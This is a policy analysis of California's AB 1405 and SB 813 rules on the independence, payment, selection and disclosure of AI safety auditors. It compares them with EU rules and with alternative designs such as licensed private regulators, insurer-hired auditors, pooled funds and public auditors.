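If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor, but says the phrase's meaning is unclear. If the audit found a serious fault that the developer then ignored, it could presumably help the person suing. A developer worried about lawsuits may therefore want a favourable audit or none.

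### Fees, shares and board seats

Neither law bars client fees. SB 813 lets an IVO take payment from the developer it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. AB 1405 forbids an audit if the auditor has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such an interest.

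The ban on payment by result protects this year's fee, but an honest report can still cost the auditor next year's work.

AB 1405's wording is broad enough to cover ties other than the audit fee, such as shares in the developer or a joint sales business. If Accenture carried out a covered audit of Anthropic, for example, somebody would have to decide whether promoting Anthropic's products could impair Accenture's judgement. Unlike the Fair Labor Association's rules on monitors' other business, the law sets no threshold for this. The Government Operations Agency could set one, because AB 1405 allows it to adopt further standards of independence.

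The laws also don't ban developers from joining an auditor, giving it grants or sitting on its board. SB 813 does require the agency to consider whether an IVO has "no operational or management dependence" on the party it assesses and is free from that party's control. An auditor with a board full of developers' employees would presumably fail this test. One seat out of 15 is harder to judge. Since the agency only has to "consider" the test, it may also be able to designate an auditor that does not fully meet it.

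The phrase "operational dependence" could cause more difficulty than membership. If it covers evaluators needing a developer's permission to use its systems, almost nobody who tests unreleased models could become an IVO. The agency will probably have to define it more narrowly, for example as a developer directing the auditor's daily work, and would then need another way to protect auditors from losing access.

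### Auditing one's own work and changing jobs

Under AB 1405, auditors may not evaluate their own work, including any system, process, control or assessment that they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the developer. A company that built a developer's system for monitoring AI agents could not then audit that system.

It is less clear whether the ban covers advice. AB 1405 itself requires auditors to describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix each problem they find. If the developer adopts those measures, the same auditor may have to judge the following year whether they worked. The ban probably does not apply, because the auditor did not build anything, but the auditor may be reluctant to report that its advice was bad.

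The law also bars an auditor from assigning someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, that person worked for the developer and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit or took a material part in it. An engineer who leaves a developer's training team in January could not audit that team's work until the following January, but could immediately audit a department where they had never worked.

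The engineer might still own shares in the developer. AB 1405's ban on financial interests applies to the "auditor", which the law defines as a person, partnership or corporation. When the auditor is a corporation, it is unclear whether the ban covers an employee's shares. The agency could settle this with a rule.

AB 1405 sets no waiting period for moves in the other direction, from auditor to developer. Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the developer while they are taking part in the audit, but they may accept one the day after the audit ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* proposed amendments to restrict this "revolving door" further.

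Auditors can therefore still hope for a job with the developer they are checking. A short ban on joining the developer they had just audited would leave them free to work for its competitors.

AB 1405 treats licensed accountants who do assurance work as meeting its independence rules, provided they follow their professional standards, including those of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates.

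This is not necessarily a loophole, because the accountants' rules are older and far more detailed than the new AI rules. But the profession wrote its rules for financial audits. The AICPA also ran the self-regulatory system under which accounting firms withheld payment in 2000 for an investigation of themselves.

### What auditors must disclose about their funding

An auditor that registers under AB 1405 must give the agency its name, contact details, certifications, working methods, a list of the laws it audits under and a self-description of up to 500 words, but it does not have to disclose who funds it.

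SB 813 requires IVOs to tell the agency and the legislature each year about changes to their governance or funding sources that bear on their independence. If an IVO gets 80% of its income from one developer when it is designated and every year afterwards, its annual report need not include that figure, because nothing has changed. The agency could ask for the figure in the application, but SB 813 does not require the agency to publish applications.

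The laws also let the developer control most publication. A registered auditor must give its report to the developer, but neither law requires anyone to publish it. The report must describe any material gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. This rule is useful, but it does little for the public if only the developer reads the report.

Under AB 1405, auditors also may not stop their employees from reporting violations to the state or punish them for doing so. An employee who saw a manager soften a finding to keep a client could therefore tell the state attorney general, even if the contract with the developer kept the audit report secret.

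### The deadlines

SB 813 gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs, and AB 1405 gave it until 1 January 2029 to open the registry. On 18 September Newsom issued an executive order that made both deadlines earlier. The criteria are now due by 1 May 2027, and the agency must complete the main work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Mondaq gives the December date for the registry in its list of deadlines but 1 May elsewhere in the same article. The ban on unregistered audits still begins on 1 January 2029.

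### What legislators removed from SB 813

SB 813 was much more ambitious in its early versions, which would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify that AI models were safe. In the first version, certification would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage. In a later one, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise.

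A certificate like that could be worth a lot of money. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer faces a 2% chance each year of losing a $1 billion lawsuit, and that a certificate halves the chance. The certificate saves an expected $10 million a year, however carefully the certifier checked. The developer would have a strong reason to choose whichever certifier was most likely to grant one. The enacted law offers a much weaker legal benefit, which weakens that incentive but also gives developers less reason to have an audit.

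Legislators also removed a commission on which developers would have had votes. The June 2026 version of the bill would have had a seven-member commission write the audit standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Two members would have come from businesses that develop or use AI, one large and one small. The others would have represented academia, civil society, workers, the accountancy board and the attorney general.

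In the enacted law, the Government Operations Agency writes the criteria. It must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so developers can still give advice but don't get the votes they would have had on the commission. Legislators may have dropped the commission for other reasons, such as cost, and two votes out of seven would not have given the industry control. The working groups could give the industry more influence than those votes if the agency has few experts of its own and relies on the companies' engineers to tell it what is practical.

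### California's November 2026 recommendations

Newsom's order also asked for ideas for stronger laws. The Government Operations Agency set them out in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the governor announced on 18 November. Four outside experts advised the agency.

California would set baseline safety standards and require companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). State-licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests. They would have sufficient access to the models and would give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

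Together, these changes would remove much of the developers' power over access and editing. A developer could no longer avoid an audit by declining to invite anyone. It might still remove passages from the public version of a report, but officials could read the original and see whether those passages contained trade secrets or only unfavorable findings. The public would have to trust those officials to object when a removal was unjustified.

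CalMatters reported three recommendations that bear directly on who selects and pays auditors.

**The state could revoke the licence of an auditor that was not independent enough.** The auditor would then lose all its regulated clients, but the threat deters only if someone is likely to catch the auditor. In the earlier example, honesty cost the auditor an expected $480,000 because it might lose a client worth $1.2 million. If the auditor has six such clients, losing its licence would cost it $7.2 million. At a 5% chance of detection, softening the report has an expected cost of $360,000, which is still less than the expected cost of honesty. The chance of detection would have to be above 6.7% to deter the auditor, so the state would probably have to re-check some audits.

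**The state should consider assigning auditors to developers.** This would address the firm's power to choose its auditor, the main source of pressure in that example. It is the most tentative of the three proposals, since it is only something for the state to consider. The Gujarat experiment does not show what assignment alone would achieve, and AI auditors need longer than pollution inspectors to get to know the firms they audit. A fixed term of a few years, which neither side could end over a bad report, might work better than assigning a new auditor every year.

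**A surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors would fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service.** Developers would still pay their auditors directly, and the surcharge would not fund audits, so it is not a compulsory levy for auditing. It would also add more to the price of a thorough audit than a quick one. With a 10% surcharge, a developer would pay an extra $200,000 on a $2 million audit and an extra $1 million on a $10 million one. A charge based on a developer's revenue or computing power would raise money without discouraging thorough audits.

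The report also proposes extending legal protection for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees. This could protect evaluators who work inside a developer, if the law counted them as contractors. It could also help people like the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, who might want to give the state information after leaving.

The legislature would have to pass new laws to put these recommendations into effect. A few weeks after their release, Wiblin noted in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none had become law and that legislators were due back on 7 December. He supports the plan and thought its prospects were good, because Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to follow through and the speaker of the Assembly had called AI safety a top priority. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer said the company was encouraged that the report had advanced discussion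 of independent evaluation, but this does not commit the company to letting the state pick the evaluator.

### Rules in Washington and Brussels

The voluntary White House Accord is much looser than California's laws. A company could meet the Accord's commitment to outside evaluation even if it chose and paid the auditor and edited the auditor's report.

Three months earlier, Anthropic had proposed stricter terms for a federal law, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer, and the people doing the review would have no major conflicts of interest. Evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review of it, including their opinion of the redactions. They would have to keep secrets such as a model's architecture, but could otherwise publish concerns about the developer's conduct.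 California's two laws give auditors no comparable right to publish. However, Anthropic's proposal would have let the developer hire its own evaluator, and its ban on financial interests might not cover fees the developer pays.

The European Union has two sets of rules. The Digital Services Act of 2022 covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must have an independent audit at least once a year and pay for it. The platform picks the auditor, but Article 37 of the act limits the choice:

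- The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- It must not have audited the platform under the act for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee must not depend on the result.

The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and publish the audit report, though it may remove confidential information. These duties go further than California's laws, which require neither an audit nor publication. But the platform can still replace an auditor whose report it dislikes. The ten-year limit is also looser than the three-year limit in Gujarat's old rules, which did not prevent false readings.

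The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, published in 2025, is voluntary. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models and calls for independent outside evaluators, which it defines as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. SB 813 uses very similar wording but omits "financial", which fits with its allowing client fees.

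The European definition is therefore stricter as written, but the code lets a developer do without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searches early and cannot find qualified evaluators. A stricter definition of independence means fewer evaluators qualify, so developers can use the second exception more often.

The EU's AI Act also lets officials bypass the developer's choice of auditor. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can demand access to the model. In June 2026, Europe appointed 60 independent experts, The Next Web reported. An expert the Commission appoints doesn't need to please the developer to get the next assignment, but might want to please the Commission.

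### Licensed regulators that developers choose

California's plan for licensed auditors resembles an older proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University and one of the four experts who advised the state. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), she and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that governments should license private companies to regulate AI. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate. Every developer would have to buy regulation from a licensed company but could choose which one. The government would check the results and revoke the licences of private regulators that did badly. Fathom, an AI policy non-profit, promoted a similar idea in California by sponsoring SB 813.

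Hadfield and Clark wanted private regulators to compete because governments often lack the expertise to regulate AI and are slow to acquire it. A private company that invented a better test could win clients and pay its engineers well. A developer could also leave a regulator that imposed pointless paperwork, which it cannot do with a government agency.

Credit rating agencies show the risk of this design, since S&P's ratings became more generous once bond issuers were paying for them. AI regulators might be under more pressure because there are few large developers. If six developers divided their business equally among three private regulators, a regulator would lose half its income if one of its clients left.

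A defender of regulatory markets can reply that nobody took away a rating agency's licence for inaccurate ratings, whereas the government in this scheme would be monitoring outcomes. Monitoring outcomes works well when accidents are common enough to count. Suppose a strict regulator and a lenient one have two clients each. Each of the strict regulator's clients has a 1% chance of a serious accident every year, and each of the lenient regulator's clients has a 5% chance. If accidents are independent, the strict regulator has about a 90% chance of going five years without one, and the lenient regulator about 60%. A government that saw a clean five-year record from a regulator, and had no other information, could be only about 60% confident that it was the strict one.

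The government could learn more by counting near misses and repeating some of the tests. Requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, as proposed in the November report, would help it count near misses. But repeating tests requires officials who understand AI well enough to run them, and the lack of such officials was a main reason for using private regulators. Still, a small expert team that checks a sample of tests is easier to build than an agency that runs all of them.

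Having the state assign private regulators to firms would remove the regulators' incentive to be lenient, but it would also reduce competition somewhat. A regulator with a guaranteed share of the work has less reason to improve. The state could counter this by giving more assignments to regulators whose results held up best when officials repeated their tests, much as Gujarat paid accurate auditors more.

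### Insurers as the auditor's client

The Institute for Law and AI has proposed relying on insurers. An insurer that must pay for the harm a model causes has a reason to find out how dangerous the model is. If the insurer hires the auditor, a lenient report costs the auditor's client money instead of saving it. The history of nuclear power and steam boilers gives this idea some support, because insurers and owners who stood to lose from an accident wanted honest inspections.

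The main problem is that an insurer cares about losses only up to the limit of its policy. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of damage, and the developer's policy covers $500 million. The expected loss is $5 million for the insurer and $200 million for the public as a whole. A $10 million audit that halved the risk would cut the public's expected loss by $100 million but the insurer's by only $2.5 million, so the insurer would not pay for it.

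Lawmakers could require larger insurance policies, but insurers may be unwilling to sell them for unprecedented harms. They could also make developers share one another's losses, as American law does for nuclear operators after a very large accident. That would give competitors a reason to want strict audits of each other, although they would also have to trust one another's auditors with their secrets.

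Insurance works less well for harms that do not lead to successful lawsuits. A court may be unable to determine which company's model helped a criminal, in which case no insurer pays. Insurers also compete for customers, so one that demands a long and intrusive audit may lose the developer to another that asks only for a questionnaire. An insurer that learns of a serious danger can also raise its price or refuse cover without telling the public why.

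### A common fund

Another option is pooled funding, one of Anthropic's suggestions for the long term. Developers would pay into a fund that hires the auditors, so a company that disliked its audit could not withhold the auditor's fee. Contributions could depend on each company's revenue or on how much computing power it uses for training.

Pooling the money is not enough if the developer still picks the auditor, as the earlier table of reforms showed. The fund also needs a legal right to the contributions, because six contributors could threaten to stop paying more easily than the Public Oversight Board's 1,200 contributors did, especially if they held seats on the fund's board.

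A well-protected fund could still become the only important customer for evaluators of advanced AI, so an evaluator that fell out with the fund's managers might find no other work. Under the present system, a developer can punish a critical evaluator, but the evaluator may still find work with the developer's rivals. Long contracts, published reasons for each choice and some money from outside donors would make evaluators less dependent on the managers' goodwill.

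The fund might also pay too much, because its managers would be spending other people's money. Nobody yet knows what a proper audit of an AI developer costs, so the fund would have to start with a guess and adjust it, whereas Gujarat's organisers could estimate the cost before setting their fee.

### Auditors who work for the government

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines auditing in nine other regimes and recommends dividing the work between public bodies and private auditors. Public bodies should be directly involved in the tests that matter most for safety, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings, mainly because the risks are high, the information is sensitive, and developers' claims are expensive to verify. Private auditors under public supervision could handle governance and security checks, as well as tests that need only a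 model's ordinary inputs and outputs.

This would put public employees where private evaluators now depend most on developers' permission. A public auditor with a legal right of entry can do its job without staying on good terms with a developer. It might also be easier to trust with secrets, since it would not be looking for work at a competitor.

But a government body can have conflicts too. A state may want developers' taxes and jobs, and its army may want their models. A government can also weaken an auditor by cutting its budget, as the SEC did with the PCAOB. The NRC's inspectors had legal powers and still missed the hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse.

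Staffing is the biggest practical obstacle to audits by public bodies. Stein and colleagues estimated that public bodies in a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees for this work. By comparison, METR and Apollo each sent six people into a developer in late 2026. If a government required public audits by law before hiring enough people, it might produce superficial reports that carried more authority than they deserved. Borrowing staff from private evaluators would help in the meantime, provided the government chose and paid them.

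The table compares the rules and designs. For those that nobody has tried, it describes the usual version.

| Rule or design | Who governs the auditor | Who pays | Who selects | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 and SB 813 | The auditor, under state criteria | Usually the developer | The developer | Nobody has to |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | The auditor, under a state licence | The developer, plus a surcharge for CalCompute | The developer, or possibly the state | The auditor reports unredacted findings to the state |
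| White House Accord | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Digital Services Act | The auditor, under EU rules | The platform | The platform | The platform, with redactions |
| EU code of practice for AI | An evaluator with no dependence on the developer | Not the developer, if payment would create dependence | The developer | Mainly the developer |
| Licensed private regulators | A private company, under a government licence | The developer | The developer | Depends on the licence |
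| Insurers | The auditor or the insurer | The insurer, through the developer's premiums | The insurer | Usually nobody |
| Common fund | The auditor, under contract to the fund | All developers | The fund | The auditor or the fund |
| Public auditors | The government | Taxpayers or a levy | The government | The government |
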